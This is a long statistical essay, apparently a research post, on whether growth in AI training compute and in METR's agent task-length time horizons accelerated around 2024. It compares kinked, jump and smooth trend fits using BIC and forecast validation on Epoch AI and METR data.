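The 2024 analysis still started at the 2010 boundary but replaced the large-scale group with the running top 10, which is less sensitive to outliers. It describes the training compute of leading models as growing faster than the field's until about 2018 and at about the same rate afterwards, rather than describing a second population that appeared in 2015. One possible cause is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

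The change of definition affects the measured growth rate. In the 2024 data, the training compute of large-scale models, as defined by the old Z-score rule, has grown 3.7 times a year since 2010, compared with 5.3 times a year for the top 10 models. Epoch AI's current database uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold unrelated to the group in the 2022 paper.

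Epoch AI recommended a growth rate of four to five times a year for forecasting. Starting from GPT-3, this gives 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, a range that includes the 5 × 10²⁵ estimated for Gemini Ultra. But the growth rate was based on data that included Gemini Ultra, so this was not a real forecast. Someone using only data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between the rate for notable models, 3.2 times a year, and the rate for the top 10, 6.9 times a year. By December 2023, the estimates from those two rates differ by a factor of 15.

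Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out a year after the analysis. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the recommended rates again gives between 3.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4's training compute is estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The trend in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures are similar. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported that training compute for notable models had grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported growth of five times a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four to six times a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months.

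A future break in the trend could come when training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a training run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. Runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate, because five years of such growth would turn a three-month run into one of about two years. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 4.2.

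The most recent trend is also becoming harder to measure. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI instead scaled up the later stages of training on a smaller model. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. At five-fold annual growth, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No run of that size is on the public record. Growth may have slowed, or developers may simply no longer publish enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs.

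## Did the doubling of AI agents' task length speed up?

METR's time horizon series is much shorter than the compute series, and the suspected break comes near its end, where tests for a break have the least power. The claim that the doubling has sped up dates from when the series was first published.

### The first estimate, in March 2025

METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. METR calculated the interval by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval therefore accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not in which models were released and when.

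METR saw signs of a faster rate before its data reached back to 2019. Its exploratory work covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of a minute or more. Time horizons doubled about every six months across all nine, but about every three months among the 2024 models alone. Only two of the models came from 2023, and METR concluded that no extrapolation from this data would be robust. It then wrote 66 tasks that take humans between one and 30 seconds, which let it measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019.

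The longer series established the long-run doubling time, but the recent one remained uncertain. The 2024 models gave a doubling time of 104 days, which a later version of the paper changed to 143. The combined trend for 2024 and 2025 was based on six models. Two of these, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the long-run trend line, but METR found the gap hard to distinguish from noise. The later version added o3, which was also above the line, by an amount that noise would rarely produce (p = 0.006).

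The two rates give very different dates for when agents could do a month of work (167 hours). Reaching that length from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes takes eight doublings. At 218 days each, the figure the paper uses in this example, they would take 4.8 years from o1's release in December 2024, ending in late 2029. At 104 days each, they would take 2.3 years, ending in spring 2027. The paper's simulations give similar dates, with a central estimate of late 2029 on the long-run trend and half the probability in 2027 and early 2028 on the 2024–2025 trend. Using the six recent models instead of the whole series brings the forecast forward by about 2.5 years.

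The paper named 2024 as the possible start of a faster trend before any later models were measured, so we can test that date on those models without correcting for a search over possible dates. The table projects both rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper at 59 minutes. The measured values come from METR and use version 1.0 of its tasks.

| Model | Released | Forecast at 212 days, minutes | Forecast at 104 days, minutes | Measured, minutes (95% interval) |
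|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 70 | 83 | 94 (48–165) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 101 | 176 | 138 (68–281) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 142 | 352 | 173 (81–411) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 144 | 364 | 289 (110–1,268) |

All four models beat the slower forecast, and three fell short of the faster one. But every model's interval contains both forecasts, and the models attempted the same tasks, so their errors are related. The two November models have a geometric mean of 224 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 141 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had already given a similar estimate in August, of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. That is a speed-up of about 50%. The post's estimate of 185 days for 2024 is far from the paper's 104 because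 a slope fitted to one year of models is very imprecise.

One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that task length grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. Growth over such a short period depends heavily on the best model at each end.

### One line or a kinked line

In early 2026, a forum user fitted a straight line and a kinked line to METR's record-setting models. The kinked line had the lower BIC, and its faster part began in February or March 2024. To check whether a few models were responsible for this result, the user removed 20% of the points at random, refitted both lines, and repeated this a few thousand times. The kinked line still did better.

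Another user, who had worked with such models for years, warned that the position of a kink is often unstable, especially when the two slopes are similar. The repeated fits gave these break dates:

| Percentile of fits | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break date | January 2023 | February 2024 | April 2024 | May 2024 | May 2024 |

Half the break dates fall within three months of one another, a narrower range than the warning suggested. However, one fit in 20 puts the break at the start of 2023 or earlier. A break that early would place GPT-4 and every later model on a single, faster trend.

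The uncertainty is larger than this spread. Each trial keeps 80% of the same models, with the same measurement errors, so the trials resemble one another. For an average, removing a random 20% of the readings moves the result only about half as much as collecting a new sample would. An estimated break date varies less predictably than an average, so even doubling the spread may understate the uncertainty.

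Some readers doubted that the BIC could settle whether the trend has a kink. One suggested stating prior odds instead, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and updating them on the data. The BIC can be used to do this roughly, since a lead of Δ points multiplies the odds by about e^(Δ/2). With prior odds of 4 to 1 against a kink, the kinked model needs a lead of 2.8 points to reach even odds. Its lead in the earlier 13-model example was 3.2 points, which would make the odds about 5 to 4 in favour of a kink.

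Epoch AI dated a 40% acceleration to October 2024. An acceleration of that size would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The forum test used the same series, but its median date for the change was six months earlier.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight trend shapes by how well each predicted later measurements. On METR's version 1.1 data, it found strong evidence that progress had become faster than implied by a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. The best predictor used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line roughly two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

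### Doubling time by start date

The simplest way to look for a recent speed-up is to leave out the older models. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for several starting years, shown here beside those from the March 2025 paper.

| First year included | March 2025 paper, days | Version 1.0, days | Version 1.1, days | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 212 (171–249) | 196 (162–223) | 196 (spliced) | 3.6-fold |
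| 2023 | 191 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 104 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

(The March 2025 figure for 2023 uses only tasks of about a minute or longer.)

Each later start date gives a faster doubling rate in all three sets of measurements. But a line that starts in 2024 ignores every earlier model, as does the second half of a two-line fit with a break on 1 January 2024. Anyone who extrapolates the 89-day doubling time has therefore chosen a breakpoint, usually after seeing the chart, without testing whether two lines are better than one.

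The steady fall in the doubling times is also weaker evidence of a speed-up than it appears. If the trend had never changed and the errors were independent, starting the fit later would be as likely to give a slower rate as a faster one. Two successive later starts would each give a faster rate than the one before a quarter of the time. The size of the change is more informative than its direction, but halving the window makes the error in the slope 2.8 times as large if the models are evenly spaced in time. METR's table gives no interval for the 2024 figures, which are based on the fewest models.

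The fits from 2023 are a reasonable compromise. Their interval for the doubling time under version 1.1, 107 to 161 days, is just below the interval for the whole version 1.0 series. The change of task suite made the recent trend steeper, so this comparison exaggerates the speed-up. But the line from 2019 also includes the recent models, which makes it steeper than the earlier trend was and understates the speed-up.

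### How much the modelling assumptions matter

In March 2026, METR tested how much its estimates depend on the statistical model it uses. One concern was that a few failures on easy tasks can distort the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR tried 11 alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures and methods that assume no particular shape, such as a rolling average. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and those for other models generally varied less. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model gave the best predictions.

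To roughly correct for errors in the task lengths, METR added more random error, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. The correction is very uncertain because the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the result. The lowest estimate, 5 hours 9 minutes, also leaves out the public tasks and allows for occasional failures on easy tasks.

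Because these corrections fall mostly on the newest models, they flatten the recent trend. METR's January estimate for the first GPT-4 was 3.5 minutes, so the rise to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 took 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. The lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 gives 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.4 months. That is still faster than the seven-month trend, but it removes nearly half of the apparent speed-up.

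### Does the 80% time horizon agree?

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed four times out of five. In the March 2025 paper, it was about a fifth as long as the 50% time horizon and doubled almost exactly as fast, every 213 days. METR describes the two trends as very similar on its time horizon page.

They are not independent measurements, however. METR takes both from the same fitted curve, using the formula

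80% time horizon = 50% time horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. If β is the same for every model, the 80% time horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% one, and the trends have to match. A β of 0.86, for example, makes it one fifth. The 80% series can only add information when β changes.

The gap between the 80% and 50% time horizons has widened recently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. METR's March 2026 figures imply an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% time horizon. Over the year between the two models, the 50% time horizon doubled every 3.2 months and the 80% time horizon every 5.1 months. The comparison is rough because the two models' results come from different versions of the tasks. One forum commenter thought the 80% chart showed a burst of progress that ended with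 o3, followed by a return to the earlier slope.

Recent models may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on shorter ones. The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons could also come from an overly flat curve for Opus 4.6. If every model's curve has the same steepness, which is the method that predicted best, Opus 4.6's time horizons are about 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%, close to the usual ratio of five. In either case, the 80% results are a reason to expect a smaller acceleration than the latest 50% results suggest.

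### The newest measurements

The newest results come from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for the chart before the update, close to the 131 days for models since 2023. The doubling time that people usually quote has therefore fallen from seven months to four, partly because they now start the trend later.

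The update also provides a second check on the competing rates. The table projects Claude Opus 4.5's version 1.1 time horizon of 320 minutes forward at each rate to 20 November 2026, when METR published the update.

| Doubling time | Start of the fitted trend | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 | 36 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 | 89 hours |

The Information reports that recent models can complete tasks as long as a work week, or about 40 hours. That is closest to the 131-day forecast. It also matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she calculated that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours.

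This check is imprecise because Opus 4.5's true time horizon could easily be twice the estimate, which would raise the slowest forecast to 38 hours. The new tasks also may not be equivalent to the old ones. Still, the result agrees with that from the 2025 models.

The faster growth may not extend beyond tasks whose answers a computer can check. In the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

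### Objections and METR's replies

*How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' time horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but in none of its attempts at tasks of two to four hours. Only six tasks were in the longer range, and most came from cybersecurity contests. Many of the 14 tasks involved skills that AI companies were deliberately training, and the task descriptions were public.

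According to a comment on the post, Opus 4.5 passed 75% of METR's tasks overall and GPT-5 passed 70%, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was twice as long. If five percentage points correspond to one doubling, shortening the doubling time from seven months to five takes only three or four extra points a year, or about six of the original 170 tasks. Another commenter estimated from the raw success rates that Opus 4.5 was one or two months ahead of the trend, not the 4.5 months that the chart implied.

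METR has largely accepted this criticism. One of the time horizon paper's main authors replied that the number and distribution of tasks were near the top of his list of limitations. Version 1.1 addressed part of the problem by adding longer tasks.

The post also argues that the exponential trend might come from the logistic curve, because overall accuracy and a fixed steepness are enough to reproduce it. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves give the same trend, and attributed its exponential shape to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' scores on them rise at a steady rate. Another commenter estimated success at each length using only nearby tasks, with no logistic curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The objection therefore applies more strongly to individual time horizons than to the slope of the trend.

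The wide intervals are harder to dismiss. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR usually answers that the models share much of this error, so the slope is more certain than any one point. This argument is strongest for models with similar time horizons. GPT-4's result depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes and Opus 4.6's on tasks of many hours, so an error in the longest tasks affects the recent slope.

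A straight line may also be the wrong shape for the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable trend shapes fit the version 1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts. A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the four shapes would probably fit the early AI models badly.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR had examined the first problem in its 2025 paper by rating tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as unclear feedback or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks, but on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and METR thought that writing a good research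 paper would score at least 9. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47% but had little effect on the doubling time.

The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian describe probably doesn't explain the speed-up. It would have made time horizons grow unusually fast in 2023 and 2024, when frontier models were moving through the easier range of 2 to 30 minutes, and then more slowly in 2025, but METR measured the opposite.

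### How large the acceleration is and when it began

The strongest evidence for an acceleration comes from models released after March 2025. Tests on the whole series are less convincing because they search the same data for the date of the change, and in the 13-model example the result depended on Opus 4.5 alone. The later models are a fairer test because METR had suggested a faster trend from 2024 before they were released. They have repeatedly exceeded the trend of doubling every seven months, so a speed-up on tasks like METR's is likely, though the measurement errors are too large for certainty.

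Estimates of the speed-up range from 40% to threefold, partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI's 40% estimate compares the trend before and after a kink in the whole series. Its twofold to threefold estimate compares reasoning models with other models and allows a jump between them. Most of the evidence fits a current doubling time of four to five months, which is 40% to 75% faster than doubling every seven months. This evidence includes the 2025 forecasts, the fits from 2023 and the November 2026 reports. The 89-day figure has less support because it uses the fewest models and METR's corrections mostly lower the latest readings.

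The start date is poorly known. The forum test points to spring 2024, and Epoch AI's search points to October. In the 13-model example, the interval for the kink runs from January 2024 to July 2025.

The assumed doubling time now affects the projected date of month-long tasks less than it did in 2025. If the time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, it had 2.1 doublings left to reach a month. It would reach that length between about July and October 2027 if each doubling takes four to five months, and in about January 2028 if each takes seven.

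## A sudden break, a one-off jump or a steady acceleration

METR's data suggest that progress sped up around 2024, but they are not enough to determine the shape of the change. It could have been a kink, a one-off jump, a jump followed by a faster trend, or a gradual acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers the same years with many more benchmarks, and Epoch AI has used it to compare several of these shapes.

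### The kink in April 2024

Epoch AI first tested the simplest kind of break by fitting two lines that had to meet to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and November 2025. The fit was best when the lines met on 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, and the RSS was 42% lower than for a single line. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, those slopes correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 3.9 months, close to METR's figures.

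The date and size of the change are both uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data and refitted the lines, the 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up ran from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1.

The strength of the evidence for a kink depends on how many parameters the break date counts as. Epoch AI counted it as one. With 17 readings, each additional parameter adds 2.8 points to the kink model's BIC.

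| Parameters counted for the date | BIC, kink | BIC, single line | Odds, if even beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0 | 50.4 | About 6 to 1 for the kink |
| 2 | 49.8 | 50.4 | About 4 to 3 for the kink |
| 3 | 52.7 | 50.4 | About 3 to 1 for the single line |

The first row is the fairest if the slope did change, because the date of a real kink counts as one parameter. If it did not, the search over dates makes that row overstate the evidence for a kink. The 17 records are therefore only modest evidence for a kink.

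Epoch AI also reports that the kink had the lower BIC in about 80% of resampled series. This does not mean the kink has an 80% probability of being real. Each series draws 17 models with replacement, so it contains about 11 different ones on average, and the repeats make it look more informative than it is.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a break in the same month, with a 1.95-fold speed-up. It used much the same benchmark scores, so the agreement adds little evidence. The paper also tested its method on simulated data with no acceleration. The method wrongly reported an acceleration of at least the chosen size in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% with the noise and the length of the series. For real data, the paper set a threshold of a twofold speed-up, which the 1.95 figure narrowly missed.

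### Five shapes for the same 17 scores

Epoch AI left the comparison with smooth growth for later work. Its published scores are enough to make that comparison and to fit a jump. The table shows least-squares fits to the same 17 records. In the two fits with a jump, the new era starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024.

| Shape | Slope, points per year | Parameters | BIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
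|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10.9 | 2 | 50.4 | 157 |
| Kink in April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 4 | 47.0 | 163 |
| Smooth (quadratic) curve | Rising from 6 to 16 | 3 | 48.6 | 163 |
| Jump, same slope | 8.8 | 3 | 46.7 | 156 |
| Jump and new slope | 8.3, then 13.5 | 4 | 46.3 | 161 |

The four more complicated shapes are within 2.3 BIC points of one another, which is too little to choose between them. Their ranking also depends on how the dates are counted. If the kink's date counts as two parameters, the smooth curve scores better than the kink. The shapes with a jump have the lowest scores only because their date is treated as given. If that date had been found by searching and counted as three parameters, their scores would rise to about 55, worse than the single line's.

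At the end of 2025, an analyst could have been fairly confident that a single line was inadequate without knowing whether progress was faster than before. A seven-point jump with no change of slope fit the data up to then as well as a near-doubling of the slope did. A later result favored the faster slope. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, about six points above the forecast from a jump alone and within two points of the three forecasts with a faster recent slope.

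The four oldest records are somewhat suspect. The models came out within 97 days of one another, yet their scores range from 104 to 119, and the lowest score, for DeepMind's Gopher, has a 90% interval 27 points wide. Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

### Scoring curves by their forecasts

The BIC rewards a curve for fitting data the analyst has already seen. Expanding-window validation tests forecasts instead. The analyst fits each curve to the data up to some date, compares its forecast with the later data, then moves the date forward by one observation and repeats.

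The nine noisy readings used earlier (0, 3, 3, 3, 5, 7, 6, 9 and 9, from a quantity that doubles every period) show why this helps. Splitting them into three eras nearly halved the RSS. The table compares a line through all the readings so far with a line through the latest three, the line a forecaster would extend after concluding that a new era had begun.

| Readings used | Next reading | Forecast from all readings | Forecast from the latest three |
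|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 9 | 9.4 | 9.3 |

The usual summary is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It is 1.2 doublings for the single line and 2.1 for the short one. Adding eras improved the fit to past data but made the forecasts worse.

In April 2026, Epoch AI applied this method to eight curves. In the formulas, t is the time since the first observation, and y is either an index score or the logarithm of the time horizon.

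| Curve | Formula for y | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can differ between the two types, with a jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet (the BIC decides) | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
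| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date, t₀ |

Under the exponential curve, the time horizon grows much faster than exponentially, because its doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage every year.

Epoch AI used four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated forecast errors for the next observation and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Before seeing the results, it chose six months as the main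 test, as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and having enough later data to check the forecasts.

The reasoning split gave the best forecasts for METR's time horizon, the ECI and mathematics. On all three measures, the reasoning models started with a jump and then improved faster than the others. For WeirdML, a single line did best.

The ranking among the accelerating curves was much less clear. Epoch AI repeated each comparison with part of the data left out, and kept a curve in its "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several smooth accelerating curves qualified, depending on the measure. Six months is too short to tell them apart. The kinked line and the quadratic curve in the earlier ECI table differ by only half a point in June 2026, even though only the quadratic curve keeps getting steeper.

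The reasoning split also relied on knowing that reasoning models were coming and that their type would matter, which no forecaster knew in early 2024. Expanding-window validation excludes later scores when estimating a curve's slope, but the analyst still chose the list of curves with hindsight. The result is therefore good evidence about what happened in 2024 but weaker evidence that a similar split would have forecast it.

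### Splitting by date or by type of model

A break by date puts every model released after that date on the new trend. A split by type fits two trends over the same period, so a model from December 2024 can be on either, depending on how its developer trained it. If a series contains only overall records, the two approaches are nearly the same, because reasoning models have held every ECI record since September 2024. They differ only if the analyst also includes the best non-reasoning models released since then.

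In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that beat all earlier reasoning models, and another to 10 non-reasoning models chosen in the same way. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The non-reasoning line is at 132.6 on that date.

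That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the reasoning line was 18 points above where the non-reasoning line would have been. The jump accounts for about a quarter of this gap and the steeper slope for the rest.

The kink in the ECI falls in April 2024, and even the upper end of its 90% interval is three weeks before the first reasoning model came out. But a kinked line cannot jump, so it has to start climbing earlier to reach the higher level in September. The two lines from September 2026, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. A sudden change in September could therefore look like a kink in the spring, even if nothing happened then.

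There is some evidence that the trend did change then. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the forum analysis that dated METR's kink to spring 2024, points out that several models without long chains of reasoning lie on the faster part of the line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version had a time horizon of 30 minutes on METR's original tasks, longer than o1-preview's 22. The post fits separate lines to the two types of model and still concludes that reasoning was probably responsible. A commenter suggested that companies may have been using similar training methods before their models began to reason at length.

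The ECI scores of non-reasoning models fit the commenter's suggestion. The best score among them barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose by 11 points in the following year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average slope of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. The change could also be noise at the start of the series, since GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score was near the bottom of that range, non-reasoning models improved at a fairly steady rate.

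The labels limit what the split can show. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap for less than six months. It also warns that reasoning at length, more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived together. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.) A split by type cannot separate the effects of these changes.

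### Reasoning training as a lasting faster trend

On this explanation, reasoning training gave developers a new way to improve models, which will keep producing gains at about the present rate. The ECI would keep rising by 14 points a year, from 162 in June 2026 to about 184 at the start of 2028.

Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the jump. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more computing power GPT-4o would have needed in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, to match o1. It fitted a curve relating compute to scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then found the point on the curve that matched o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute, although o1 probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. A comparison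 of two Claude models gave a gain of about tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. About half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer.

The relationship between compute and capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that a tenfold increase in compute would add roughly 9 points to the ECI. The measured jump was about half that, which is unsurprising because the tenfold estimate comes from mathematics and science tests on which reasoning helps most.

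A single jump does not explain a faster slope, which requires reasoning training to keep improving, and so far it has. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, as it would under a lasting new trend. These rates do not support a continuing acceleration, but the data cannot exclude a mild one. Under the quadratic curve fitted earlier, the record would have risen about 2 points a year faster in the second period than in the first, and errors of two or three points in the scores could hide that difference.

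The main weakness of this explanation is that 21 months of steady growth would look the same even if the cause were about to run out.

### A temporary catch-up

Reinforcement learning used very little compute when reasoning models first appeared, so developers could increase that compute many times over without making the whole training run much more expensive. Once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. Progress would then slow, and the ECI would be higher than before but rise at a rate closer to the old one. If the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute ended in June 2026 and the ECI's slope returned to 6 points a year, the ECI would be about 172 at the start of 2028, 12 points below the forecast that assumes the faster trend lasts.

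The figures from 2025 made this seem likely to happen soon. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts the reasoning stage of training at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with more than 10²⁶ for the largest complete training runs. It also reports that reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, a pace that would close a hundredfold to thousandfold gap in 6 to 15 months. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that the gap would close within perhaps a year, after which reasoning compute would grow about fourfold a year and progress in reasoning models might slow.

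In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord gives a reason to expect a sharp slowdown. Using OpenAI's benchmark results, he calculates that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The early increases in reinforcement learning were possible only because they started from a low base. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would require a millionfold increase, which would take ten years at fourfold growth a year. If he is right, most further gains will have to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

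The expected slowdown had not appeared by June 2026, when the record was still slightly above the fitted line. No model had beaten that record by 1 September, but those 12 weeks were shorter than the 15 weeks between o1 and the next reasoning record. The catch-up could be ending later than predicted. Reasoning training may also have become more efficient, or developers may have replaced its contribution with other gains. Each possibility makes the explanation harder to refute and less useful for dating a slowdown.

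*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes a more specific prediction. Its model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying AI model's ability and one for reasoning. One curve can rise steeply while the other levels off, so a series of separate advances can look like steady exponential growth. When fitted to METR's data, the curve for underlying ability is steepest in November 2024 and the curve for reasoning is steepest in June 2026. The paper predicts that the time horizon will then level off unless there is another breakthrough.

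An S-shaped curve is at half its final height at its steepest point, so each of the model's two curves can at most double after June 2026, and the model allows less than fourfold growth in total. Its forecast up to July 2026 is close to METR's long-run line, which was at about six hours by then, so its ceiling is below roughly 25 hours. In November 2026, models were reported to complete 40-hour tasks, well above that ceiling. Given an error of a factor of two and a change of tasks, these reports do not quite rule the model out, but it would need different parameters to fit them comfortably.

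Ge and colleagues also fitted one S-shaped curve to the whole series and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. That curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. But the errors are measured in minutes, not doublings, so a 10% error for a model with a 160-minute time horizon counts ten times as much as a twofold error for a five-minute model. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few points. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the curves were fitted in different ways, and they present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The record in June 2025 was about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes five days after the last model in their data.

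### An artefact of benchmarks in mathematics and code

The third explanation is a change in what the ECI measures. Reasoning models are strongest in mathematics and programming, and many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test those subjects. As such benchmarks make up more of the ECI, the index measures general ability less and these skills more, so models that are good at mathematics and programming appear to rise above the old trend.

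Differences in benchmark slopes could add to the effect. The ECI formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve apart from its difficulty and slope. One critic calculated that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and argued that this may show up as extra capability in the index. METR's series has a comparable join between very short software tasks and longer ones, and frontier models passed it at about the time of the apparent acceleration.

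If this is right, the agreement between the ECI and METR's data is weaker evidence than it looks. The two were already closely related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Both measures also cover the same models and similar skills, so a single flaw could make both trends appear to change in the same year.

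WeirdML fits the explanation best because it showed no acceleration and it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, the series has only about one year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might well have missed a real change.

The gains from reasoning are uneven. Epoch AI found almost no benefit on GeoBench, where models guess where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. However, only about 10% of the benchmarks in its database showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores also rose on VPCT, a test of visual physics. The sample favours reasoning models, because benchmarks mostly consist of questions with answers that are easy to check, and those are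 the easiest to train on.

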